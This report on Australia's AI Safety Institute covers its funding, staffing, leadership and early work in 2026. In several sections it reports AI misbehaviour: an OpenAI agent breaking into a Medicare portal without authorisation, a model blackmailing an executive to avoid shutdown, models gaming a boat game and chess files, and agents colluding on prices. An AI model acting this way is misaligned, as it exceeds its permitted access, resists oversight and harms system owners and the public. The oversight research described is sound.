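The government gave the Institute $29.8 million over four years, enough for perhaps 20 to 40 staff. The Institute's access to unreleased models depended partly on the people it could hire, because an AI company has more reason to share a model with testers who can tell it something new about it. The Institute had no permanent head until May 2026, by which time it had missed its promised "early 2026" start.

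### The budget, year by year

The institute's funding first appeared in Treasury's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26*, the December budget update. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Portfolio Additional Estimates Statements 2025-26* (2026) give the same amounts to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Financial year | MYEFO, $ million | Department, $ thousand |
|---|---|---|
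| 2025–26 | 3.6 | 3,587 |
| 2026–27 | 10.5 | 10,526 |
| 2027–28 | 7.8 | 7,754 |
| 2028–29 | 8.0 | 7,981 |
| Sum of the column | 29.9 | 29,848 |

Two totals circulate because of rounding, as the last row shows. The exact amounts add up to $29.848 million, which rounds to the $29.8 million that Treasury states. The rounded yearly amounts add up to $29.9 million, the figure that Tim Ayres announced and ABC News later repeated. The Department used $29.8 million in *2025-2026 Additional Estimates*, a table it prepared for senators.

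iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* contained a larger mistake. It reported funding of "just shy of $30 million a year" for four years, about four times the real amount.

Australia's financial year starts in July, so the $3.6 million for 2025–26 covered only about six months. Treasury does not explain why funding is highest in 2026–27, but the most likely reason is set-up costs such as recruitment, secure offices and computing equipment.

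From 2029–30 the Institute receives $7.9 million a year with no end date, just below the $8 million minimum that Good Ancestors asked for in January 2025. Many measures in the same budget update run out after two or three years, and their supporters then have to argue for renewal. The Institute's funding will continue unless a later government cuts it.

All of this is "departmental" money, which pays a department's own running costs, rather than "administered" money, which departments pass on to others, for example as grants. The Institute can therefore hire staff and buy services, but its budget includes no grant programme for university researchers.

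The Institute was a small part of the government's spending on AI that December. iTnews reported $225.2 million over four years for the public service's own use of AI, about seven and a half times the Institute's budget. Most of this was for a secure platform and chatbot called GovAI, but $7.7 million was for the Digital Transformation Agency, partly to set up a committee to advise on high-risk uses of AI inside government. The committee should reduce the Institute's workload, since campaigners had often cited government systems such as Robodebt as a reason to create an institute.

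The statements from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources also show cuts of about $54.6 million over the same four years to consultants, contractors, labour hire and other non-wage costs. These cuts apply across the Department and may not affect the Institute. But a new public body can get scarce skills quickly through short contracts, and a department told to spend less on contractors will be slower to approve them.

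### How many people the money could employ

The budget papers give staff numbers only for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources as a whole, so any figure for the Institute is an estimate. The Department expected to receive $677.0 million for running costs in 2025–26 and to have an average of 3,404 staff, which is about $199,000 per person, including salary, office space and computers. If the Institute's staff cost the same per person, $7.9 million would pay for about 40 people.

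This estimate is probably too high, because the Department also expected to earn $102.5 million from other sources, which helps pay for its staff. Including that income raises the cost per person to $229,000 and lowers the estimate to about 34 people.

Specialists who can test frontier models also cost more than most public servants, and they need computing power. If the Institute set aside a quarter of its money for computing, outside contracts and travel, and spent an average of $300,000 on each employee, including overheads, it could employ about 20 people. Both assumptions are guesses, but neither is excessive given that AI companies compete for the same staff.

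Only one of the four teams the Department planned was for technical evaluation. If half the staff had technical jobs, the Institute would have between 10 and 20 people to test models.

A group of that size can do good work on a few subjects. For example, it could contribute to a joint international test or study how AI agents might attack Australian government systems. But it could not examine each new frontier model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks while also investigating biased recruitment software and harmful chatbots, all of which fall within the Institute's mandate.

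Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, raised the same problem in May 2026. He told ABC News that the "big challenge" would be to give "meaningful support and advice given the level of funding it's got", and that the Institute would need to choose its subjects carefully. That advice is sensible but hard for a government body to follow, because ministers had given the Institute a broad remit and any minister or regulator could reasonably ask for help with any part of it.

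### Comparison with other countries

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, compared the Institute's budget with those of three foreign institutes in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026). Weatherall's figures, converted into Australian dollars, were about $460 million for the United Kingdom from its 2025 spending review, about $50 million over five years for Canada, and about $11 million a year for Singapore. The figures cover different periods. The British review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so the annual British figure depends on how the institute's money is divided between the two.

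| Institute | Per year | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | $7.5 million | 27 cents |
| Canada | about $10 million | about 24 cents |
| Singapore | about $11 million | about $1.80 |
| United Kingdom | about $115 million to $153 million | about $1.65 to $2.20 |

The table suggests that Britain's budget is the exception among the four, so advocates' usual comparison with Britain makes Australia look uniquely underfunded. Australia's budget is the smallest, but it is about three quarters of Canada's and slightly higher per resident. Singapore's is about 50% larger than Australia's, although Singapore has less than a quarter of the population.

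For testing, the total budget matters more than the amount per resident, because a thorough examination of a model costs about the same in a small country as in a large one. Australia, Canada and Singapore all have much smaller total budgets than Britain. None of the three could expect to cover the whole field alone, so they have good reason to divide the work.

Weatherall also noted that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. At that rate, it spends as much as the Institute's four-year budget in less than ten hours. Testing a model is much cheaper than building one, so an evaluator doesn't need to match a developer's spending. But OpenAI can easily outbid the Institute for people with either skill.

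### The calls for more money

Kate Chaney asked for the largest increase. In November 2025 she had called for a well-resourced institute without naming a sum. On 30 April 2026 she proposed up to $100 million a year, more than 13 times the Institute's average budget, in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article for the public policy website Pearls and Irritations. She called the Institute "underfunded" and described the proposed sum as a rounding error in a federal budget of $735 billion.

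Her main evidence was Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back from public release because it considered the model too dangerous. The British institute had been able to test it early, but Australia had not. Chaney attributed this to funding, writing that the British institute received 16 times as much as the Australian one. That ratio is about right, since Weatherall's figures imply one between 15 and 20.

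The British institute's large budget only partly explains its access to Mythos. The money let it hire people whose findings were useful to Anthropic, but AI companies had also promised its predecessor access in 2023, and the institute had worked with them for more than two years. The Australian Institute had not yet opened in April 2026, so it would not have received Mythos that month even with $100 million.

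Chaney also argued that an institute would protect the AI industry from bad regulation. Without reliable technical advice, she wrote, policymakers might be too cautious and "inadvertently crush a huge industry". This was a clever argument to put to a government worried about productivity, but the danger was remote, since ministers had dropped the mandatory guardrails only five months earlier.

The Institute could not have spent $100 million well at first. If it again set aside a quarter for computing and contracts and spent $300,000 on each employee, it would have needed about 250 staff to spend the rest, in a country where few people have tested frontier models. But Chaney's figure was an upper limit, and a gradual increase would have fitted her proposal. Even $20 million a year would have more than doubled the Institute's resources, while staying well within the range Good Ancestors had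 suggested to the Treasury.

The federal budget came less than two weeks after Chaney's article, and its main technology measures were for things other than the institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Budget 2026-27* highlights changes to research funding and new money for CSIRO, the Australian Space Agency and the National Measurement Institute. Pollock (2026), in *AI Accelerator initiative and Digital ID development win big*, reported up to $70 million for projects that help businesses and researchers develop and sell AI. The headline item in *Federal Budget 2026-27*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons, is $654.3 million to keep the government's digital identity system secure.

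The clearest sign that the Institute's budget did not change is that Weatherall gave it in July as $29.4 million over four years, which is probably a slip for $29.8 million and in any case not an increase. Weatherall also reported strong support for a much bigger budget at that month's AI Safety Forum in Sydney. This shows that the demand had spread beyond Chaney and Good Ancestors, though many people at such an event work in AI safety and could expect to benefit from an increase.

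### The posts the Department advertised

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for a general manager to set up and run the Institute. The department's general managers lead branches and belong to Band 1, the lowest of the Senior Executive Service's three bands. According to the advertisement, neither the Institute nor the post was statutory. In its table for senators, the department listed Simon Writer, head of the Technology and Digital Policy Division, as the official responsible for the measure.

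This was a modest rank for a job that would require building relationships with the technical leaders of overseas AI companies, briefing ministers and working with intelligence agencies. The general manager would answer to a division head. A branch head can give the frank advice that Chaney had wanted, but has less standing to insist on it than the head of an independent agency.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources looked for someone with "deep familiarity with technical (frontier) AI and safety research" who also understood Australian regulation. It welcomed applicants from industry, start-ups and universities, with degrees in computer science, mathematics, cyber security, economics, law, behavioural science or other relevant subjects. The branch would combine technical experts with teams for policy, coordination and engagement, but the advertisement did not give the number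 of staff.

A second advertisement was for a Head of AI Safety Research and Testing, who would run the technical programme day to day, design tests and lead Australia's part in international testing. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected candidates to have five years of rigorous empirical research experience, typically in machine learning or a related quantitative field. It also accepted people from psychometrics, behavioural science or systems engineering.

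This second advertisement described the Institute's work in terms familiar to the campaigners. It listed weapons of mass destruction, stronger cyberattacks, "loss-of-control scenarios", attempts to manipulate public opinion, and wider risks from increasingly capable general-purpose systems. The National AI Plan, by contrast, had said little about losing control of AI. Officials evidently expected the testing team to concentrate on frontier risks, even though the Institute as a whole also had to cover everyday harms.

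### What might attract specialists

In late 2025, Good Ancestors surveyed 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy to find out who would want these jobs and why. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported the results on 13 January.

The most common choice, at 67.9 per cent, was that strong international connections would attract respondents or people like them to the Institute. Respondents also liked the idea of a clear mission to identify catastrophic risks, with a mandate to deal with them. One saw a chance to "break the US-China binary" in discussions of AI safety. Another thought Australia could specialise in biological risks because of its experience with quarantine and agricultural diseases.

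An overly bureaucratic culture was the greatest deterrent, with 90 per cent saying it would be a deal-breaker. More than half said they would not take a job at the Institute if its budget was less than $10 million a year.

The Institute meets that last condition in only one of its first four years, 2026–27. If respondents meant what they said, more than half would have ruled out working there. But they could set such a condition in a survey without giving anything up, and people who care about AI safety might accept a job they had called underfunded. The Institute also needed only a few dozen recruits.

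The result on bureaucracy is harder to dismiss, because the government had made the Institute a branch of a large department, subject to public service rules on hiring, travel and publication. But the finding is still vague, because hardly anyone wants to work in an "overly bureaucratic" organisation, and people may disagree about when ordinary procedure becomes excessive.

Good Ancestors, which ran the survey, had campaigned for the Institute, and people who already shared its interests were the most likely to respond. The question about what would attract "them or others like them" also mixed respondents' own plans with guesses about their colleagues. The percentages are best read as the opinions of a sympathetic group, some of whom might have applied.

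One result is more convincing because it did not simply match the charity's usual emphasis on frontier AI. When asked what the Institute should work on, 58.2 per cent of the specialists chose both catastrophic risks and broader problems such as privacy and bias, while 30.6 per cent wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks and 11.2 per cent preferred the broader problems alone. Most therefore supported the wide mandate the government had just announced, although they also wanted more money than the government provided.

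### Kate Conroy's appointment

Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, started as general manager in May 2026. The government did not announce her appointment at first. ABC News learned of it from two people who were not authorised to speak publicly, and the Department then confirmed it.

Conroy has a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers University in the United States, where she worked on the theory of knowledge, cognitive science and applied ethics. According to ASPI's speaker biography, *Dr S. Kate Conroy*, her first degree was in the history and philosophy of science, and she specialised in the philosophy and psychology of statistics. This background is relevant to the Institute's work because anyone judging a test of an AI model has to decide how much a limited set of results can show about behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

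Conroy had spent most of her career in government and defence. She was chief scientist of a defence research centre on autonomous systems, where she co-wrote technical reports and developed toolkits for the ethical use of AI by armed forces. She then advised the Queensland government on evaluating and managing the risks of its AI systems. Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute* (2026) lists her as a co-author of the *National Framework for the Assurance of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which Australian governments adopted in 2024. Assurance here means checking that a system works as intended and that someone is responsible for it.

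She also kept her post as the air force's lead for responsible AI. In that role she had helped introduce the first AI system to run live on one of its aircraft, the Poseidon maritime patrol plane. The system presents incoming data to the crew, who make the decisions, and Conroy called it "a helper, not a decider". In 2022 she had published a paper warning that armed forces could turn their own people into "bad apples" by handing more wartime decisions to AI.

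Keeping the air force role has an advantage, because the Department wanted a manager who could deal with the intelligence agencies and Conroy was already used to working inside the defence establishment. But the role takes Conroy's time away from a new organisation with few staff. It could also create a conflict of interest if the Institute ever had to assess a system that the air force uses, because Conroy might have approved it.

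### Should an ethicist run a testing body?

ABC News noted that the government chose a specialist in AI ethics over a conventional technical expert or a former regulator. The reporter, CW, called Conroy "very qualified" in a newsletter piece, *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, but thought the choice "sends a message about what the government wants from this role".

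CW did not say what the message was. One reading is that ministers wanted someone to help the government and businesses use AI responsibly, more than someone to investigate the most dangerous models. Conroy's work on frameworks for government AI fits this reading, as does the Department's description of her as "general manager, AI governance" when it confirmed the appointment.

Conroy's title also predates the Institute. Niki Strachan had been acting general manager of AI governance since May 2024, according to *Niki Strachan*, a profile by IPAA ACT, a professional body for public servants. The Department seems to have built the Institute out of an existing branch and given Conroy that branch's title until the Institute opened. Conroy's later ASPI biography lists her as general manager of the Australian AI Safety Institute.

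The appointment did not match what some campaigners had wanted. Michael Noetel had hoped for a frontier AI specialist with credibility in Silicon Valley, and the Department's advertisement had also stressed frontier models. Conroy had published mainly on military systems and government use of AI. Leading researchers might hesitate to join a testing body if they doubted that its head could judge their work.

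There is still a good case for Conroy, who had spent years getting public bodies to adopt safeguards for AI. The head of a small branch spends much of the time on budgets, hiring and persuading other agencies. A machine learning expert who had never worked in government might have found this harder than Conroy would find the technical material. The Institute's remit also includes unfair automated decisions and other everyday harms, which an ethicist with government experience is well suited to address. According to Weatherall, Conroy said at the July forum that the Institute would work on both frontier risks and current harms, with attention to the most vulnerable people.

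The choice made the technical appointments more important, because someone else would have to win the respect of the AI companies' researchers. The first appointee the government named was Paul Salmon, who was due to start in July as Safety Science Research Lead. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech to that event, Charlton called Salmon a leading international expert. In March 2025, Salmon had signed the campaign's open letter asking for an institute.

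Salmon has a background in how people work with complex systems, which is useful for understanding how accidents happen, but not in machine learning. Charlton did not say whether the Institute had filled the post of Head of AI Safety Research and Testing, for which the Department had wanted experience with frontier models. He did say that the team included people who had worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. This is an encouraging sign that the small budget had not put off everyone with frontier experience. But he did not say how many such people the team had or how senior they had been, and he gave no headcount for the Institute.

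### The late start

In November 2025 Ayres said the Institute would be running early in 2026. In April the Department was still holding information sessions for unions, industry groups and community organisations about setting it up. According to ABC News, Conroy was the first confirmed member of staff when she started in May. The Department's spokesperson would not give an opening date, saying only that the Institute would be "operational soon".

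The Institute opened around the middle of the year. In mid-July Charlton described it as "up and running" and said it had begun testing models "in its first month of operations", but did not say when that month began. On any reasonable reading of "early 2026", the Institute was at least two or three months late.

A delay of that length is common for a new government office. The ministers announced the Institute just before the long summer break, and recruiting a senior public servant can take months. The government had also moved faster than it did with the AI advisory panel, which spent 15 months in preparation and never met. Even so, the slow start would not have reassured the survey's respondents, who had named bureaucracy as their greatest worry.

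The delay mattered because AI kept advancing. The British institute was among the first organisations to publish an evaluation of Claude Mythos in the northern spring, when its Australian counterpart had no permanent head. The Institute had $3.6 million to spend by 30 June, and Conroy arrived with less than two months of the financial year left. Some of the money presumably paid the officials preparing for the opening, but very little of it could have gone to testing.

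## The Institute's first work and the proposed AI regulator, 2026

When the Institute opened in mid-2026, it took over international testing work and a research project that the Department had already started. It also began testing frontier models, though ministers have said little about those tests. In July the Prime Minister promised binding AI standards, mostly for data centres. In September ministers learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal, and by November they were proposing the kind of regulator they had declined to create a year earlier.

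### The joint tests

Members of the International Network hold joint exercises to test AI systems and compare methods. According to the *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute, Australia has contributed to exercises on how countries test foundation models (the large models underlying many AI products), how AI works in different languages, and the risks of AI agents.

The network's third exercise, on agents, had two parts. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led tests of cyber security. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that the two countries published the findings in 2025, when the network's directors met in Vancouver. Australia took part in both parts of the exercise, relying on researchers from CSIRO and outside organisations for the technical work.

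Agents are harder to test than chatbots. A tester can judge a chatbot by reading its answer, but an agent takes many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and may do something harmful on the way to a correct result. An agent booking a flight might send the customer's passport number to the wrong website. The network's members wanted to agree on how to test for such failures, so their exercise was more useful to other testers than to a minister who wants to know whether a particular product is safe.

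The Institute can now do some of this work itself. It has technical specialists, and its partners include the Australian Signals Directorate, the signals intelligence and cyber security agency. That should make confidential testing easier.

### What the agreements give access to

In May 2026 Australia signed a memorandum of understanding with the UK during a visit by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety. The two countries' institutes will share information about AI capabilities and ways of testing them, do joint research, and support the International Network, according to Ayres and Charlton's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*. Australia signed an agreement with Canada's institute in the same month.

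The British agreement is probably the more valuable, because the British institute had been developing its methods since 2023. An Australian team can reuse a good test much faster than it could design one. But the ministers did not list access to models among the benefits. Companies that show British testers their unreleased models would presumably have to consent before Australians could examine those models too. Without that consent, the Institute might learn what British testers had found but be unable to check it. Australia would then still depend on others for its knowledge of the newest models, which Greg Sadler had wanted an institute to prevent.

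The Institute also has memorandums with frontier AI companies. In its description of itself, it does not name the companies or say whether its staff can examine a model before release, which is the main thing it would want from such an agreement.

In July Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister, described the Institute as "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI". Later in the speech he said only that it was testing frontier models "with technical partners", which it could do without special access, using versions already on sale. The following week, six ministers repeated in a joint statement on consumer safety that testing had begun. Neither the speech nor the statement identified a model or included any results. A new organisation can reasonably take time to publish, but outsiders cannot yet judge how good the testing is.

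### The first publication

The Institute's first publication, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), examined what can go wrong when AI agents deal with one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote it for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It continued the work of the Department's *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), which had identified six ways in which groups of agents can fail, four months before ministers announced the AI Safety Institute.

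The main idea is that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the same title, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), gives an example from a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and been corrupted, and all of them switched to trying to recover it. They carried on even though people repeatedly told them there had never been a list.

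One organisation can fix a problem like this if it controls all the agents. Reid and colleagues therefore sort systems by how much control the organisations involved share:

| Type of system | Who is in charge | Example of a failure | Possible safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation runs every agent | One agent's mistake spreads to the rest | Fixed formats for messages between agents; saved versions to return to |
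| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on common rules | Competing sellers' agents push up prices together | Shared monitoring; automatic halts |
| Open environments | Nobody | One agent poses as many to build a false reputation | Identity checks that link agents to the people behind them |

The pricing example shows why the second type needs common rules. Suppose two sellers' agents each raise a price by a dollar. Each sees that the other has matched the increase, so both continue. They have exchanged no messages, and neither seller told its agent to collude. Neither seller's records would look suspicious on their own, but someone monitoring both could spot the pattern.

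Reid and colleagues collected and organised existing evidence, but did not run new experiments or recommend policies. Their most useful contribution for the government is probably identifying who can act on each risk and where nobody can. A consumer regulator could use this to decide whether to approach a company or ask for a new law. Alexander Saeri, one of the campaign's experts, and the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall commented on drafts.

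The study leaves out failures by a single agent. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published it on 10 August, a lone OpenAI agent had already broken into a government website, but nobody in the government knew.

### Charlton's priorities

Charlton gave the fullest public account of the Institute's plans at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney in mid-July. He said its three goals were to test AI models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to risks, and to influence how other countries develop and govern AI. He also said policy had to deal with both everyday harms, such as an automated welfare decision that nobody can explain, and frontier risks, but he spent most of the speech on frontier risks.

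Charlton was most concerned about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. In a 2016 experiment, OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles collecting points without finishing the race. In a more recent experiment, a model that was losing at chess altered the files recording the positions of the pieces. A third model, acting as an email agent for a fictional company, used blackmail in 96 per cent of trials to stop an executive from shutting it down. Charlton acknowledged that researchers had engineered the blackmail scenario. These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

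Charlton took comfort that testers were finding these behaviours "before they can be discovered in the wild". The OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal more than three weeks earlier, though he could not have known this.

The speech went much further on loss of control than the National AI Plan had seven months before. Charlton said that aircraft cannot fly without a certificate of airworthiness and that unaligned AI should likewise stay out of critical infrastructure, a comparison campaigners had used during the 2025 election. But Charlton also defended the policy of leaving AI to existing regulators. They can keep an unsafe system out of some settings, such as medical devices, but they have no general power to check whether a model is aligned before companies use it.

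The Institute is supporting a research project, led by CSIRO with help from British partners, on how people can supervise very capable AI systems and verify their work. If an AI writes thousands of pages of code in an hour, nobody can read it all, so its supervisors have to check samples or use another AI to do the checking. They then need some way of knowing whether those checks are reliable. Charlton expected results before the end of 2026. Working through CSIRO lets the small Institute take part in research it could not staff alone, though much of the resulting expertise will remain outside the Institute.

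### Standards for data centres and plans for consumers

In the same week, on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate a set of Australian Standards for AI. The detailed commitments mostly concern large data centres. He said operators would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their consumption when the grid needed it and use water efficiently. The government also promised that companies would not train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. The Office of AI, set up that day in the Prime Minister's department, would put the standards into effect.

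The law firm Baker McKenzie called this a "course correction", because the National AI Plan had preferred voluntary guidance and small changes to existing laws. The government was again willing to write new AI law, but the standards differed greatly from the Australian AI Act that campaigners had wanted. The Prime Minister mentioned safety among the requirements for data centres but did not say what it would involve. A company could train a dangerous model in a data centre that met every rule on power and water.

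On 20 July the government turned to the effects of AI on people who use it. Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, set out five areas of work:

- a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to prevent harm by designing their products safely
- further changes to privacy law
- AI safety at work, through an existing forum of government, employers and unions
- possible changes to consumer law on AI shopping agents and on shops that use surveillance to set prices
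- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

Ministers promised legislation only for the duty of care. On the others, they agreed to consult, discuss, examine options or develop a framework. A week earlier, Weatherall had called for a digital duty of care to address some online harms that AI makes worse.

The list may make the Institute's broad remit more manageable. Ministers outside the industry portfolio lead all five areas, so the Institute can advise them on the technology without having to design the legal remedies itself. None of the five areas covers how companies build and test frontier models, which the OpenAI incident soon made an urgent subject.

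### The breach of the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information, or deleted anything.

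Documents tabled in Parliament in November show that the news spread slowly. The table takes its timeline from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and the date of the public announcement from Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
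| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the Institute and senior cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |
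| 23 September | Albanese tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The company apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better.

The Institute is supposed to warn the government early about risks like this, but it found out at about the same time as the Prime Minister's office. No law required OpenAI to tell the Institute sooner. Either OpenAI was one of the companies with a memorandum and still did not contact the Institute first, or the Institute had no formal link with one of the most important developers.

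This agent was running inside OpenAI during training and evaluation, so better testing of public models would not have helped. To catch the problem in advance, an outside tester would have needed to work with the company at that stage or know how it monitored its own experiments.

### Parliament's inquiry

Both houses of Parliament had appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, a month before the public heard about the breach. Its remit covered productivity, jobs, barriers to adoption, copyright, deepfakes and national security, and it had only about three months, until 30 November, to report.

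OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee on 6 October that the company had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). He said staff could now stop a model's training if it used the internet improperly, and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. The company had little to lose by agreeing to this, since it had already been forced to apologise for reporting this incident late.

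The next day, Toby Walsh, the AI scientist who had questioned the Institute's funding in May, wrote in The Guardian that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. When Walsh gave evidence on 21 October, the committee's deputy chair, the Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions beforehand. Brookes (2026) described the exchange as awkward in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*.

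The committee had already sent Albanese a letter of early advice on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

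Placing experts inside companies is a better response to what happened in June than testing finished products would be. The condition on training could also work, because the companies want Australia's land and renewable energy for data centres. But it would not bind a company that trained its models elsewhere, and that company's agents could still reach Australian systems over the internet, as OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare portal.

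The committee chose security agencies for early access to unreleased models, so members evidently thought of these models as a security matter first, though the Institute works with those agencies and might well do the tests. It is also not entirely certain whose advice the letter contained. In The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), the news agency AAP reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator's concern about interference. If the accusation is true, the letter is weaker evidence of what Parliament wanted independently of ministers.

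### The rapid review

In September the government also ordered a rapid review of how it had handled the breach. The Prime Minister's department led the review, joined by the Institute, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review gave the Institute a chance to influence policy within months of opening. But it was not independent, because the agencies involved were carrying it out, and Services Australia was helping to examine its own conduct.

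The reviewers found OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in timing and method. They also criticised the government's procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and did not suit an incident without an attacker. Because nobody was sure how novel the event was, the government did not consider its wider implications early. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet concluded that the breach mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness, and that more incidents were likely.

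On 10 November the government released the 18 recommendations and backed all of them (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident*). It initially withheld the findings, but the Prime Minister's department has since published them.

The first recommendation, which is closest to the Institute's work, is to exchange more information with frontier developers, including through technical collaboration, secondments and contact with a taskforce that OpenAI had set up for Australia. Institute staff who spent six months at an AI company would learn things about its models that no public test could show. They might also become reluctant to criticise a possible future employer.

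The second recommendation is that the government keep encouraging AI companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, because their presence would give it more leverage over them. The third is that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Accepting this commits the government only to considering such reporting, but the plan it announced at the same time included compulsory reporting.

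A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem in June. OpenAI took about four weeks to email Services Australia after documenting the breach, and a strict rule could have removed most of that delay. The news then took another nine days to reach the Institute, a delay that better procedures inside the government could have shortened. But the longest delay, of up to 54 days, came before OpenAI had documented the breach, which it found by reviewing billions of agent runs. To shorten that delay, the rules would also have to make developers monitor their agents properly.

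The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Under such laws, a company can be guilty if it did not take adequate steps to stop a wrong committed on its behalf, even if nobody in charge intended it. This would suit cases involving AI agents, because OpenAI has described the breach as unintentional and it would be hard to prove what, if anything, an agent intended.

### The proposed regulator

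Albanese announced the plan for an AI safety regulator on the same day. It would enforce new duties on the developers of frontier AI. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, lists the main ones. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls while they develop a model as well as after they release it
- assess the risks of their systems
- let third parties evaluate their models
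- report incidents to the government
- keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks, the policies that describe how they manage dangerous capabilities.

The first duty would cover systems that are not on sale, like the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. The third would change the Institute's position most, because the Institute would assess models as the government's technical expert and companies could no longer refuse without risking a penalty from the regulator.

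Testing and punishment would stay in separate bodies, as most advocates had wanted since 2024. This may not fully preserve the Institute's good relations with companies, because engineers who talk freely to a scientific adviser may consult a lawyer first if the adviser's findings could lead to a fine. That is probably a smaller drawback than having no right to see the model.

The proposal places duties on frontier developers, a handful of mostly foreign companies. It is narrower than the mandatory guardrails that the government dropped in 2025, which would also have covered businesses that only used high-risk AI. Local businesses therefore have less reason to object this time, though the United States government may be more likely to.

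The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The bill will have to define which models count as frontier AI, which is difficult because a threshold based on computing power could soon be out of date. It will also have to specify whether assessments take place before training, before release or at intervals throughout. Parliament would need to give either the Institute or the regulator the legal power to demand a model, and Australia would need a credible way to penalise a company with few staff or assets in the country.

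The new work would also strain the Institute's small budget. If the law requires it to assess every frontier model, and companies can challenge the findings, it will need many more staff or have to contract out much of the testing.

Ministers also want AI companies to invest in Australia. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) carried an AAP report describing the government as trying to punish poor safety without discouraging investment. The rapid review treated these aims as less opposed, arguing that attracting companies would increase the government's influence over them. That influence helps only if ministers are prepared to use it, and they may hesitate to fine the owner of a large data centre they fear losing.

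The joint committee's final report, published by 24 November, made more than 40 recommendations and also dealt with a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee supported training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do so, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. It also wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. The report did not prompt Albanese's plan, which he had announced two weeks earlier, but it may help the bill through the Senate because members of both major parties sat on the committee. A year earlier the Coalition had praised the government for avoiding an AI Act.

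## How far advocates shaped the Institute

On the day the ministers announced the Institute, Greg Sadler, speaking for Australians for AI Safety, said it "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" by the people who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs. His group had organised much of that effort and had an interest in taking credit. Ayres and Charlton did not name any campaign in their media release, and at the press conference they traced the decision to Seoul.

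Cabinet papers would be the best evidence of why ministers agreed, but the Department blacked out the cabinet passages in the briefings it released. The remaining evidence is indirect: how closely the Institute matches what advocates wanted, when the government acted, and who was talking to ministers' offices at the time.

### What advocates asked for and what they got

The table compares the campaign's main requests with what the government had done by December 2026. Not every advocate made every request.

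| Request | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI safety institute | Announced one in November 2025 and opened it in mid-2026 | Granted |
| Tests of advanced models | Began testing with technical partners, but has published no results | Granted, quality unknown |
| Safety research | Published a study of AI agents and is supporting a CSIRO project | Granted on a small scale |
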